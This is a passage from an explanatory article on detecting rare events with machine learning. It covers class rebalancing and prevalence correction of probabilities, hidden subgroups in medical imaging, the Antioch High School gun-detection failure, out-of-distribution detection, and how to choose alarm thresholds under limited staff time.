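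Developers can also create synthetic events with a generative model or a simulator. *VAE-Inf* (2026) argues that the quality of generated events is limited by the generator, which was trained on very few real ones. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second network trained to distinguish generated examples from real ones, often produce near-copies of a few examples. A simulator can do better if it contains knowledge that the real examples don't provide. For instance, a physical model of how oil spreads on water could produce slicks unlike any of the 41 in the collection, although a detector trained on them might learn to recognise flaws in the simulation that real slicks do not have.

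Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of the event. The model learns what normal cases look like from negatives, which are plentiful, and gives high scores to cases that deviate from them. It can in principle flag a kind of event that nobody has seen before. But many unusual cases are harmless, and some events look ordinary. In the RARE25 challenge, which had 158 training images of neoplasia, teams used several of the other methods described here, but none used anomaly detection.

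| Method | Helps with the ratio | Helps with too few events | Prevalence correction restores probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights, random over-sampling | Yes | No | Roughly |
| Random under-sampling | Yes | No | Roughly |
| SMOTE | Yes | Slightly | Not reliably |
| Focal loss | Yes | No | No |
| Logit adjustment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard-negative mining | Yes | No | No |
| Pretraining | No | Yes | Not needed |
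| Synthetic events | Yes | If they are realistic | Not reliably |
| Anomaly detection | Avoids it | Avoids it | Scores are not probabilities |

### Correcting probabilities for prevalence

The last column of the table concerns a side effect of rebalancing. A model trained on equal numbers of events and negatives estimates probabilities as if half of all cases were events, so its estimates are far too high on real data, where events are rare.

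Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p). For a case with given features, they equal the odds before anyone looked at the case, multiplied by how many times more common those features are among events than among negatives. Balanced training sets the first factor to 1, when in the running example it should be 1/99,999. The second factor stays the same if the events and negatives in the training data resemble the real ones. In logarithms, the correction is to add the log-odds of the true prevalence and subtract the log-odds of the training prevalence:

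corrected log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(true prevalence / (1 − true prevalence)) − ln(training prevalence / (1 − training prevalence))

For a score of 0.99 from a model trained on balanced classes, this gives:

4.595 − 11.513 − 0 = −6.918

That converts back to a probability of 0.099%, or about one in a thousand. The balanced model's score would have to be 0.99999 for the case to have an even chance of being an event. A system that rounds to two decimals would show both scores as nearly the same number, so storing log-odds is better.

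The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so AUROC stays the same. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction of this kind on simulated data and on records from a large stroke trial. Corrected models were generally much better calibrated than uncorrected models trained on rebalanced data, and discriminated equally well. The same formula also corrects for prevalence shift, such as when a hospital buys a detector developed at a clinic with sicker patients, as long as only the share of events differs.

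Adding a single constant to the log-odds cannot correct methods that distort different scores by different amounts. For example, when a group of cases has a true event rate of 1 in 100,000, focal loss with a γ of 2 is smallest if the model gives them all a probability of about 1.5%, which is too high by about 7.4 in log-odds. For a group with a true rate of 1%, the loss is smallest at about 15%, which is too high by about 2.9.

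Tree-based models can give unreliable probabilities after plain under-sampling, even when the probabilities are corrected. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) predicted human-caused wildfires in a region of Alberta. Each case was a square of ten by ten kilometres on one day, and only 0.06% of the training cases had a fire. They trained random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, on all the fires and between 1% and 10% of the other cases, then used a formula to correct the probabilities for the under-sampling. The total number of fires predicted should have been about the same each time, but it varied with the share of cases without a fire that were kept and the number of features each tree considered at a time. The largest total was over 40% higher than the smallest.

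Part of the reason is that the correction magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. In a simulation that kept 3% of the negatives, the highest scores of two forests were 0.984 and 0.952 before correction, and 0.649 and 0.373 after it. Phelps and colleagues recommend methods that learn the pattern of errors from data, such as beta calibration, but those methods need events kept out of training. Even if the developer estimates only one constant to add to the log-odds, ten events leave the corrected odds uncertain by a factor of nearly two in either direction.

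### Tests of rebalancing

Rebalancing would be worth the extra work of recalibration if it made models much better at telling events from negatives. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested whether it does for standard logistic regression and for a penalised form that limits overfitting. They compared unchanged training data with random under-sampling, random over-sampling and SMOTE.

A real example used a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, trained on 2,695 women, of whom 518 had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with every method, but calibration was good without rebalancing and poor with it. At a threshold of 50%, the standard model trained on unchanged data caught only 31% of the malignant tumours, the kind of result that leads developers to rebalance. Lowering its threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data,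 gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as rebalancing, roughly 70% to 75% each.

They then simulated 24 situations 2,000 times each, varying the number of patients (2,500 or 5,000), the number of features (3 to 24) and the share of cases that were events (30%, 10% or 1%). The median AUROC was never lower without rebalancing than with it, and under-sampling often reduced AUROC, particularly when there were few events. They measured calibration with the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. Its median was close to 0 without rebalancing but −4.5 or lower with rebalancing when events made up 1% of cases, which means the models overstated the odds about 90-fold or more.

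The prevalence formula gives almost exactly this number, since the log-odds of 1% are −4.6. At 10%, the formula gives −2.2 and the simulations gave −2.1 or lower. At 30%, the formula gives −0.8 and the simulations gave −0.7 or lower. Most of the harm was therefore predictable, and it was also easy to undo. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues recalibrated the models, the median intercepts returned to nearly 0 in every case except one, where under-sampling 2,500 patients with 1% events left about 25 events and 25 negatives, too few for standard logistic regression with 24 features.

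The study covers only logistic regression and event rates down to 1%. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including random forests and two methods designed for imbalanced data, with event rates as low as 2%. Models trained without rebalancing were always at least as well calibrated as those trained with it, and recalibration did not always correct the rebalanced models' miscalibration.

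Andersen and colleagues ran the broadest test on real data, covering 605,842 patients and outcomes ranging from sepsis survival to low blood sugar in intensive care. They rebalanced the training data to equal classes and left the test data unchanged. AUROC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and calibration generally got worse. SMOTE lowered AUROC the most in a model of undiagnosed diabetes, from 0.84 to 0.73.

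In one exception, under-sampling raised a random forest's AUROC for low blood sugar from 0.88 to 0.91, on a dataset of 3.7 million measurements, 1.85% of which were events. But its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the improvement was probably among lower-ranked cases, which would not help an operator who can handle only a few alarms.

There is much less evidence on deep networks. Andersen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on survey answers from 253,680 American adults, 13.9% of whom reported diabetes. Its AUROC was 0.83 on unchanged data and 0.80 to 0.82 after rebalancing. Rebalancing did not improve TabPFN either. In both data sets more than one case in ten was positive, so nearly every batch of 128 would contain many events. The tests are therefore little evidence of how rebalancing would affect a network trained with only one event in every 780 batches.

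Some studies report benefits from resampling. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, on deaths after heart surgery, describes work in which combining several resampling methods improved the detection of rare deaths after operations. It also describes a study in which resampling seemed to improve discrimination for some algorithms but often made them overestimate risk.

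Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that rebalancing followed by recalibration is only worthwhile if it improves discrimination. That seems too strict for very rare events, because under-sampling makes it possible to train on years of data with limited computing power, and putting events into every batch can make a network's training more stable. Catching more events at a fixed threshold is a poor reason to rebalance, because the operator can lower the threshold instead, ideally to a level based on the consequences of misses and false alarms.

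### VAE-Inf

*VAE-Inf* combines anomaly detection with training on a few labelled events. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each case into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder network approximately reconstructs the case from the code. In the first stage, both networks train only on negatives. The program then summarises the codes of all negatives in one normal distribution, with a mean and a spread for each number in the code.

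A case's score measures how far its code lies from that distribution. The program projects the code onto 32 random directions, and for each direction it calculates:

(projected code − projected mean)² / projected variance

The score is the average over the directions. In the second stage, the encoder trains further on both classes, with a penalty for each negative that lies too far from the mean and each event that lies too close. For card fraud, the boundary was a value of 16, or four standard deviations. The program draws batches of events and negatives separately, so this stage also rebalances the classes.

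To keep the false-positive rate at or below δ, the developer sorts the scores of n negatives kept out of training from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − δ) × (n + 1), rounded up. Over repeated uses of the procedure, the average false-positive rate will then be at most δ, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as future negatives resemble the held-out ones. The procedure does not guarantee any level of recall. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-out negatives, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999, which the invented detector receives in a day.

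The main test used 284,807 card payments, of which 492, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. The training set contained 295 of the frauds. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| VAE-Inf, both stages | 0.975 | 0.856 |
| DeepSAD | 0.955 | 0.841 |
| PReNet | 0.980 | 0.705 |
| FeaWAD | 0.969 | 0.569 |
| DevNet | 0.961 | 0.453 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.862 | 0.260 |
| VAE-Inf, first stage only | 0.875 | 0.043 |

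The last row is the most informative. After the first stage, which trains on normal payments alone, the model had an AUPRC of 0.043. Training on 295 labelled frauds in the second stage raised this twentyfold. In a second data set, where the "events" were Americans with high incomes, the first stage had an AUROC of 0.43, worse than random, because high earners were not unusual in the way the model measured. So even a few hundred labelled events can improve detection far more than a detailed model of normal cases. The comparison doesn't show how much the first stage contributes, since *VAE-Inf* reports no results for the second stage alone.

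Its lead over the other methods is also modest. On card fraud, it beats DeepSAD by 0.015, which is about as large as the variation between runs. All five competitors are anomaly detectors, and four also learn from labelled events. The comparison includes no ordinary classifier with class weights, such as boosted decision trees, so it cannot show whether modelling normal cases works better than standard training.

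For two other data sets, the researchers cut the share of events in the training data to about 0.2%. VAE-Inf still came first, with an AUPRC of 0.96 for network attacks and 0.52 for high incomes. But the test sets kept their original shares of events, 2.4% and 6.2%, so the results show how well the method learns from fewer examples but not how many false alarms it would raise when events are rare.

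The card data are closer to real conditions, though accepted fraud on Pix is about 30 times rarer. At one threshold, VAE-Inf caught 86 of the 98 frauds in the test set, a recall of 88% (Wilson interval 80% to 93%). It wrongly flagged 92 of 56,864 honest payments, a false-positive rate of 0.16%, similar to the invented detector's. Its precision was 48% in the test, but would be about 0.5% if one payment in 100,000 were fraudulent.

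### Adding a language model's reasoning

When an event is described in text, a language model may recognise it from general knowledge, without any training examples. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) uses this idea in two steps. First, a small reasoning model, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, receives instructions but no examples. It reads a text such as a patient's clinical notes, writes out its reasoning and predicts whether the event will happen.

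A second, much simpler model then learns to predict whether the first one was right. Its inputs are the words and word pairs in the notes and in the reasoning. If it predicts with enough confidence that the first model was wrong, the program reverses the first model's prediction. Bulgakov and Turchin argue that this turns a rare-event problem into a balanced one, because right and wrong predictions are both common.

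They tested the method on three data sets and compared it only with the language model's own predictions:

| Task | Cases | Share of events | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that lead to a payment | 9,530 | 21.5% | 31.1%, 31.1% | 39.1%, 39.1% |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 9,209 | 22.2% | 31.6%, 35.6% | 16.0%, 45.3% |
| Cardiac arrest in hospital | 8,931 | 2.3% | 3.7%, 4.4% | 42.5%, 42.5% |

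Only cardiac arrest is rare by ordinary standards. Going by the published rates, its test set included about 40 arrests. The language model detected 17 of them and raised about 440 false alarms. The second step removed about 70 of the false alarms and detected no additional arrests.

Judging whether the language model's predictions were right was a more balanced task because the model was wrong in about 26% of these cases. Nearly all its errors were false alarms, so the second model had many of those to learn from but few missed arrests. The method made the ratio less lopsided without easing the shortage of events. With a better first model, the imbalance would return. The invented detector is wrong in only one case in a thousand, so a program that tried to predict its errors would also face a rare-event problem.

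Bulgakov and Turchin also estimate savings, assuming that acting on an alarm costs 2% as much as an event and always prevents it. The estimated saving rises from 20% to 23% for cardiac arrest and from 15% to 43% for returns to hospital. But by their formula, treating every patient would save about 91% of the cost of returns to hospital, so on those assumptions the hospital would do better without a detector. For cardiac arrest, the detector saves more than treating every patient, which would save 13%. If the intervention worked only half the time, though, the detector's saving would drop from 23% to about 2%.

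The study does not show whether the reasoning helps, because it has no comparison with a simple model trained directly on the notes. The reported results also use the confidence level that worked best on the test set, which tends to make them too favourable.

Cardiac arrests make up 2.3% of the cases in the data, a higher share than in the registries that Bulgakov and Turchin cite, which record 1.2 to 10 arrests per 1,000 admissions. At 1.2 per 1,000, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.24%, or about 400 alarms for each arrest caught. The test also used only one prediction per hospital stay, made six hours before the arrest or before a comparable moment for other patients. A hospital doesn't know when that moment is, so it would have to run the detector repeatedly during each stay, and most of the extra cases would be negatives.

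## Unusual cases within the rare class

Recall is an average over all events, and events of the same class can differ greatly from one another. Suppose that 90% of the invented detector's events take a common form, of which it catches 99%, and the other 10% take an unusual form, of which it catches 9%. Its overall recall is:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90

The detector still catches 90% of events, but nearly all the events it misses are now unusual ones. In 1,000 days it misses about 9 of 900 common events and 91 of 100 unusual ones. If developers train the next version on the 900 events this one caught, the weakness carries over, because only nine of those examples, or 1%, show the unusual form.

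### Harm-weighted recall

Ordinary recall also treats every miss as equally bad. Harm-weighted recall instead counts each event by the damage it would do if nobody caught it:

harm-weighted recall = total harm of the events caught / total harm of all events

If an unusual event does 20 times as much damage as a common one, then for every 100 events this gives:

(89.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 20) / (90 × 1 + 10 × 20) = 107.1 / 290 = 37%

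A second detector that catches 85% of both forms has lower ordinary recall than the first, but its harm-weighted recall is still 85%. It does better than the first if an unusual event does more than about 1.7 times the damage of a common one, so an operator choosing between them only needs to know whether the ratio is above that level.

Other comparisons depend more on the weights. A bank can weight each payment by its amount, but a school would have to put a number on how much more harmful a gun is than a knife. A tester who sets the weights after seeing the results can also choose ones that make the detector look better. Harm-weighted recall is also less certain than ordinary recall because a few events make up most of the total, and here ten unusual events account for 69% of the harm. If a detector is equally good at both forms, harm-weighted recall measured on 100 such events is about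 as uncertain as ordinary recall measured on 21.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Testers can apply these weights only if they know which form each event takes, and the labels in a test set often don't record this. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and carry different risks, so a model can fail on one type while its overall score remains high.

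They tried several ways of finding such subgroups. In one, called schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups and labels the test cases accordingly. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network had an AUROC of 0.994 and an overall recall of 98.1%. Its recall was 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% on the 38 fractures the radiologist classed as subtle. By these figures, cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about seven of the twelve misses.

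In an error audit, an expert looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that the network missed showed no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, and the AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. If scores follow normal curves of equal spread, catching 90% of the cases with drains would mean flagging about 18% of the negatives, while catching 90% of the cases without drains would mean flagging about 59%. The network had apparently learned to rely on the drain, so it performed worst on untreated patients, who most need to be detected.

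A program can also search for subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the features the network had computed for them, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, so anyone comparing them would probably have noticed the pattern. The same method found almost nothing in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, although the network's AUROC there ranged from 0.76 for degenerative joint disease to 0.98 for metal implants. Poor labels may explain part of that gap, since only 60% of the degenerative cases were originally labeled abnormal.

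Later work shows that the pneumothorax failure is avoidable. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial network on subgroups that included patients with drains, patients with fractures and patients lying down. They report an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which trapped air builds up pressure. Performance was statistically non-inferior in every subgroup. These results are good evidence about the subgroups they tested, one of which was already notorious, but weaker evidence about subgroups that nobody has thought of.

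Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used better tools for automatic search. Their program divided images into 15 groups using the classifier's predictions and image features from CLIP, a network trained on ordinary pictures and captions. On chest X-rays, it repeatedly found groups in which the classifier's accuracy was below 60%, while accuracy in most groups was around 90%. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

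On skin lesions, the program found a group of 721 negatives and 17 cancers in which the classifier was only 5% accurate. It got about 701 of the 738 cases wrong, and at most 17 of those errors could be missed cancers, so at least 684 were false alarms. The classifier might even have caught all 17 cancers. When events are rare, a search for groups with low accuracy mainly finds clusters of false alarms. A search for missed events has to compare recall, which in this group would be calculated from 17 cases.

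### The curse of rarity

Finding a weak subgroup doesn't supply the examples needed to fix it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of safety-critical situations, such as a near miss with a pedestrian who moves unexpectedly, also makes the available examples harder to learn from. Weather, road layout and the behaviour of other road users combine in so many ways that two near misses may have little in common. In driving data, ordinary situations can outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while Liu and Feng estimate that existing rebalancing methods can handle ratios of only about a thousand to one. The shortage also gets worse as cars become safer, because they get into fewer critical situations.

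Liu and Feng's mathematical argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training should change a network's weights. At each step, the program computes a gradient for every case in a batch and changes the weights according to the average. They assume that the gradients of ordinary cases average out to zero, so only critical cases contribute useful information. In any finite batch, however, the ordinary gradients do not cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise.

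For example, take a single weight and a batch of a million cases, one of which is critical. Suppose each ordinary case pushes the weight up or down by 1 at random, and the critical case pushes it up by 1. The useful part of the average push is then one millionth, but the random part is typically about one thousandth, a thousand times as large. If the program ignores the ordinary cases, the random part shrinks to about one millionth, because only the number of critical cases in the batch is still left to chance.

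The general result compares the variance, which is the square of the typical random error:

variance using all cases ≥ variance using only critical cases / share of critical cases

Liu and Feng say the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity by the number of zeros in the share. Halving the share doubles the ratio between the two variances. The result requires ordinary cases to affect the weights about as strongly as critical ones. Liu and Feng consider this roughly true early in training, when the weights are still close to their random starting values.

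The argument applies better to a program learning to drive than to a detector. A detector needs negative examples, because a model trained only on events could label everything an event. With the log loss, negatives that the model already recognises also produce only small gradients, so they add little noise. For detectors, the more serious part of the curse is the variety of critical situations, which leaves very few examples of each.

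Liu and Feng propose three remedies. First, developers can make better use of rare data by training mainly on critical moments, searching fleet recordings for them or generating new ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that crash data alone is not enough, because the program must also learn from near misses. Second, developers can build models that reason from general knowledge, as people do when they learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Large language and vision models might provide this, although they sometimes produce false information. Third, engineers can make critical situations less common, for instance with rules that enforce defensive driving or with roadside sensors that detect traffic around corners. Liu and Feng don't test how well the three would work together. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that a developer can make substantial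 progress despite the curse, but it doesn't show which methods were responsible.

### Four causes of a miss

More training data can cure some misses and have no effect on others. It helps to separate the causes:

| Cause | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | A hairline fracture, or a small patch of early cancer like those in RARE25 | A better image or a lower threshold |
| Unfamiliar form | A collapsed lung without a drain, when most training cases had one | Examples of that form |
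| Event outside the sensor's reach | A gun that no camera can see | More sensors, or sensors of another kind |
| Adversary who adapts | A thief who keeps each payment just below the amount that raises an alarm | Frequent changes, and tests by people trying to evade the detector |

An adversary can exploit any of the other weaknesses, which makes average recall unstable. The hypothetical detector has 90% recall when one event in ten takes the unusual form. If the events are attacks and half of the attackers switch to that form, recall falls to 54%, even though the detector is unchanged. If all of them switch, it falls to 9%. When attackers can learn which attacks succeed, recall on the feasible form of attack that the detector catches least often is therefore a better guide than the average.

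### The Antioch High School shooting

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed another student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, wounded a second and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's software, which searches security-camera footage for visible guns and sends apparent matches to a person to check. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that the software was active but did not detect the gun. Omnilert told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the student did not brandish the gun in view of any camera running the software. The company has since recommended that schools enable detection on every suitable camera.

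Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that the company's chief executive denied that the system had failed to recognise a gun. A spokesman for the school district said that the software detected the guns of police officers who arrived later. This suggests that the software was working, but not that it could have detected a gun outside its view.

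District officials gave a slightly different explanation, blaming the shooter's distance from the cameras, Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. If the gun was in view but too small in the picture, the signal was weak, and a test with distant guns could have revealed the problem. No test on images of visible guns could have revealed it if the gun was out of view. On 1 May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system, as NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports. According to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, the lawsuit alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility limited the system. If a court examines these claims, it may establish which explanation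 is right.

Recall over shootings is the product of two rates:

recall over shootings = share of shootings in which a gun comes into view in time × recall on guns in view

Suppose that the software recognises 95% of visible guns, and that in 40% of shootings the gun comes into view before the first shot. The software would then detect the gun before the first shot in 38% of shootings. Perfect recognition would raise this only to 40%, while doubling the share of shootings in which the gun comes into view in time would raise it to 76%. A published score on images of guns measures only how well the software recognises visible guns.

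The first factor may be low because, as Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa, shooters often hide a weapon in a bag or jacket and take it out just before using it. The response may also come too late. At Antioch, the student fired ten shots within 17 seconds. Omnilert says that in most cases its system starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after detecting a weapon, so if it had detected the gun at the first shot, the response might have started after the last one.

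The missed detection before a 2022 stabbing at a school in Utica, New York, had a different cause. A student carried a hunting knife in his backpack through entrance scanners made by another company, Evolv, and later attacked a classmate with it. The district responded by raising the scanners' sensitivity, which doubled the rate of false alarms, according to a Federal Trade Commission complaint that Gizmodo describes. Raising the sensitivity was at least a possible remedy because the knife had passed through the scanners. At Antioch, no change of threshold would have helped if the gun was out of view.

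### Out-of-distribution detection

A common proposal for handling unfamiliar forms is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A second program uses anomaly detection to find cases unlike the training data and sends them to a person. In the simplest version, the program computes how many standard deviations a case lies from the average. If payments on a card average $100 with a standard deviation of $40, a $400 sofa lies 7.5 standard deviations above the average and raises an alarm. A thief's $110 purchase on the same card raises no alarm, because it lies only a quarter of a standard deviation above the average.

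Real OOD detectors use many features, yet they can fail in the same way. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight of them on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. These are the best results that any of the eight achieved on some of the faults:

| Fault | Best AUROC |
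|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensor readings | 0.999 |
| Engine control stuck on one action | 0.919 |
| Sensor readings that arrive late | 0.697 |
| Altered motion only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

Late readings are hard to detect because each was correct a moment earlier and looks normal on its own. A detector has to compare each reading with the readings and actions before it. If scores are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, an AUROC of 0.697 means a false-positive rate of about 71% at 90% recall. *OOD-RL-Bench* covers one simple simulation and mainly demonstrates a test method, so its exact figures may not apply to other systems. Detectors that check readings one at a time would still have the same problem there.

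*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a similar limit in medical imaging. Out-of-distribution (OOD) methods catch extreme outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how a machine took the image, even when those differences make a classifier worse. The paper also notes that training tends to make networks ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the task. An OOD method cannot detect an unusual event if the network features it uses leave out what makes the event unusual.

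An OOD program also adds false alarms. In 100 days, about ten events of the unusual form occur, and the invented detector misses nine of them. Suppose an OOD program flags half of those nine and 0.1% of all negatives. It would find four or five more events but raise about 10,000 more false alarms. That is roughly 2,200 false alarms for each additional event found, compared with about 111 for each event the original detector finds. The program could still be worthwhile if the unusual events are very harmful, but staff would have to check twice as many cases a day.

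### Listing subgroups in advance

Testers can also list the important subgroups beforehand and require a minimum recall for each. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises them to mark relevant subsets in the test data and evaluate each separately, and calls such evaluation an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that professional bodies could agree on standard lists. A shared list would stop developers from reporting only the subgroups on which their systems do well, and it would have exposed the weakness on cervical fractures.

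The list soon runs out of events, though. The invented detector processes one event of the unusual form every ten days, so collecting 299 of them for a test would take more than eight years. Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. Four yes-or-no attributes, such as sex, age over 60, type of scanner and the presence of an implant, give 16 groups, so 160 events would average ten per group. Even if true recall were 90% in every group, the chance that at least one group scored 70% or lower would be more than two in three. A group with a true recall of 60% would have about a one-in-six chance of scoring 80% or higher. A tester would therefore raise concerns about some groups with good recall and pass some with poor recall.

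Testers can ease the shortage by collecting extra events from a few important subgroups, either from sources such as several hospitals' archives or by creating them, and then weighting the results to match the true mix of subgroups. This works only for subgroups that they know about and can recognise in the records. The results can also depend heavily on which attribute defines the subgroups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the miss rate of a detector for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, differed by only 3 percentage points between the sexes but by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. A test that compared only men and women would have missed the gap between age groups.

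Training has the same limitation. Some methods minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that these methods need groups that developers already know or can approximate, and that clinically important failures do not always match the available records. A radiologist found the chest drain problem by looking at the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also point out that new treatments and diseases can make a complete list of groups incomplete at any time.

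A tester can at least estimate how incomplete a list is. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the kinds of event that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events seen

If four of 100 recorded events are each the only one of their kind, about 4% of future events should be of a kind that nobody has seen. This estimate assumes that future events come from the same mixture of kinds as past ones, but an adversary can change that mixture at will. It also includes only events that somebody discovered, so if the detector tends to miss unfamiliar kinds, the true share of new kinds is probably higher.

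## Setting alarm thresholds under limits on staff, time and computing

Training determines how a detector ranks cases, and the operator then decides how far down that ranking to raise alarms. That decision depends on how serious a missed event is compared with a false alarm, and on how many alarms people and computers can check in time.

### Minimising expected cost

An operator who can put a price on errors can calculate the threshold. Let p be the probability that a case is an event, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the case unflagged costs p × C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when:

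p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm costs $20 in staff time and a missed intrusion costs $20,000, the operator should flag every case with a probability above 1 in 1,001. This threshold assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If a prompt alarm prevents only half of the damage, the cost of a miss should be entered as the $10,000 that the alarm saves, and the threshold rises to 1 in 501. The calculation also needs calibrated probabilities, so it fails on the uncorrected scores of a model trained on rebalanced data.

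If scores are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, a case exactly at the invented detector's threshold has about a 1 in 1,920 chance of being an event. That threshold is best if a miss is about 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm. At Erbacher's pace of five minutes a check, a miss would have to be as bad as losing 160 hours of staff time. Lowering the threshold slightly adds only alarms about as weak as the weakest existing one. Precision, about 1 in 112, is therefore the wrong figure for this decision, because it averages over all alarms, including very strong ones.

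### Capping the false-positive rate

People often can't agree on how much harm a missed event does. The Neyman–Pearson rule works without that estimate. The operator sets the highest tolerable false-positive rate, then chooses the threshold that gives the highest recall within that limit. This suits detectors whose false alarms harm someone directly, such as a customer whose card stops working. It also suits attacks of unknown frequency, because the rule doesn't use prevalence. VAE-Inf sets its threshold this way. The Pediatric Sepsis Data Challenge ranks models by their recall at a fixed maximum false-positive rate (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, 2026).

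Even with a cap on the false alarm rate, the workload grows with traffic. If traffic doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 cases a day, a limit of 0.1% would allow 200 false alarms a day instead of 100.

### Flagging the top k cases

When staff time is scarce, the operator can flag only the k highest-scoring cases, where k is the number that staff can review. For example, a security team might be able to handle only 20 false alarms a day instead of 100. Among 99,999 negatives, that is a false-positive rate of 0.02%, which puts the threshold 3.54 standard deviations above the negatives' average score. The average event scores 4.37 standard deviations above the negatives' average, so the threshold is 0.83 standard deviations below the average event, compared with 1.28 before. With normally distributed scores, this lowers recall from 90% to about 80% and raises precision from 0.9% to 3.8%.

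For a team that faces 100 false alarms and about one real event a day, a higher alarm threshold might cut false alarms by 80% but lower recall by ten percentage points. Over 100 days, the team would save 8,000 checks and miss about ten more events, or roughly 800 checks saved per extra miss. At five minutes a check, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than the loss of about 67 hours of staff time.

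Nobody can know a day's top 20 cases until the day is over, so in practice the operator sets a threshold that gives 20 false alarms a day on average. Chance alone will produce more than 27 on about one day in 20. A threshold that adjusts itself to hold the number of alarms at 20 has a worse fault, because if an intruder opens 50 suspicious sessions in one day, at most 20 of them can raise an alarm.

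The choice of rule matters most when conditions change. If events became ten times as common and costs stayed the same, the expected-cost rule would lower the score threshold, allow about 520 false alarms a day instead of 100, and catch 96% of events. A cap on the false-positive rate would not change the threshold. A fixed alarm budget would raise it slightly, because the extra true alarms would use up part of the budget.

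### Beating the trivial policy

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a detector may not be worth running. In *Learning to Live with False Alarms* (2005), Drummond and Holte compared detectors with a trivial policy: never act, or act on every case, whichever leads to the smaller loss. They measured the share of the trivial policy's loss that the detector removes. If never acting is wrong in 1% of cases and a detector is wrong in 0.4%, the detector reduces the loss by 60%, provided missed events and false alarms are equally harmful.

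They calculated this reduction for ideal classifiers, which make the best possible use of scores that overlap between events and negatives. One of these removed 80% of the loss when events and negatives were equally common and errors on each were equally serious. With ten negatives per event it removed about half, and with 50 about a quarter. Two weaker classifiers performed almost the same as the trivial policy at about 20 negatives per event. As the number of negatives per event grows, the threshold has to rise to limit false alarms, until most events score below it.

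On three public data sets, a standard decision-tree program did worse than the trivial policy once the imbalance was large enough. On the hepatitis data set, this happened close to the actual share of events.

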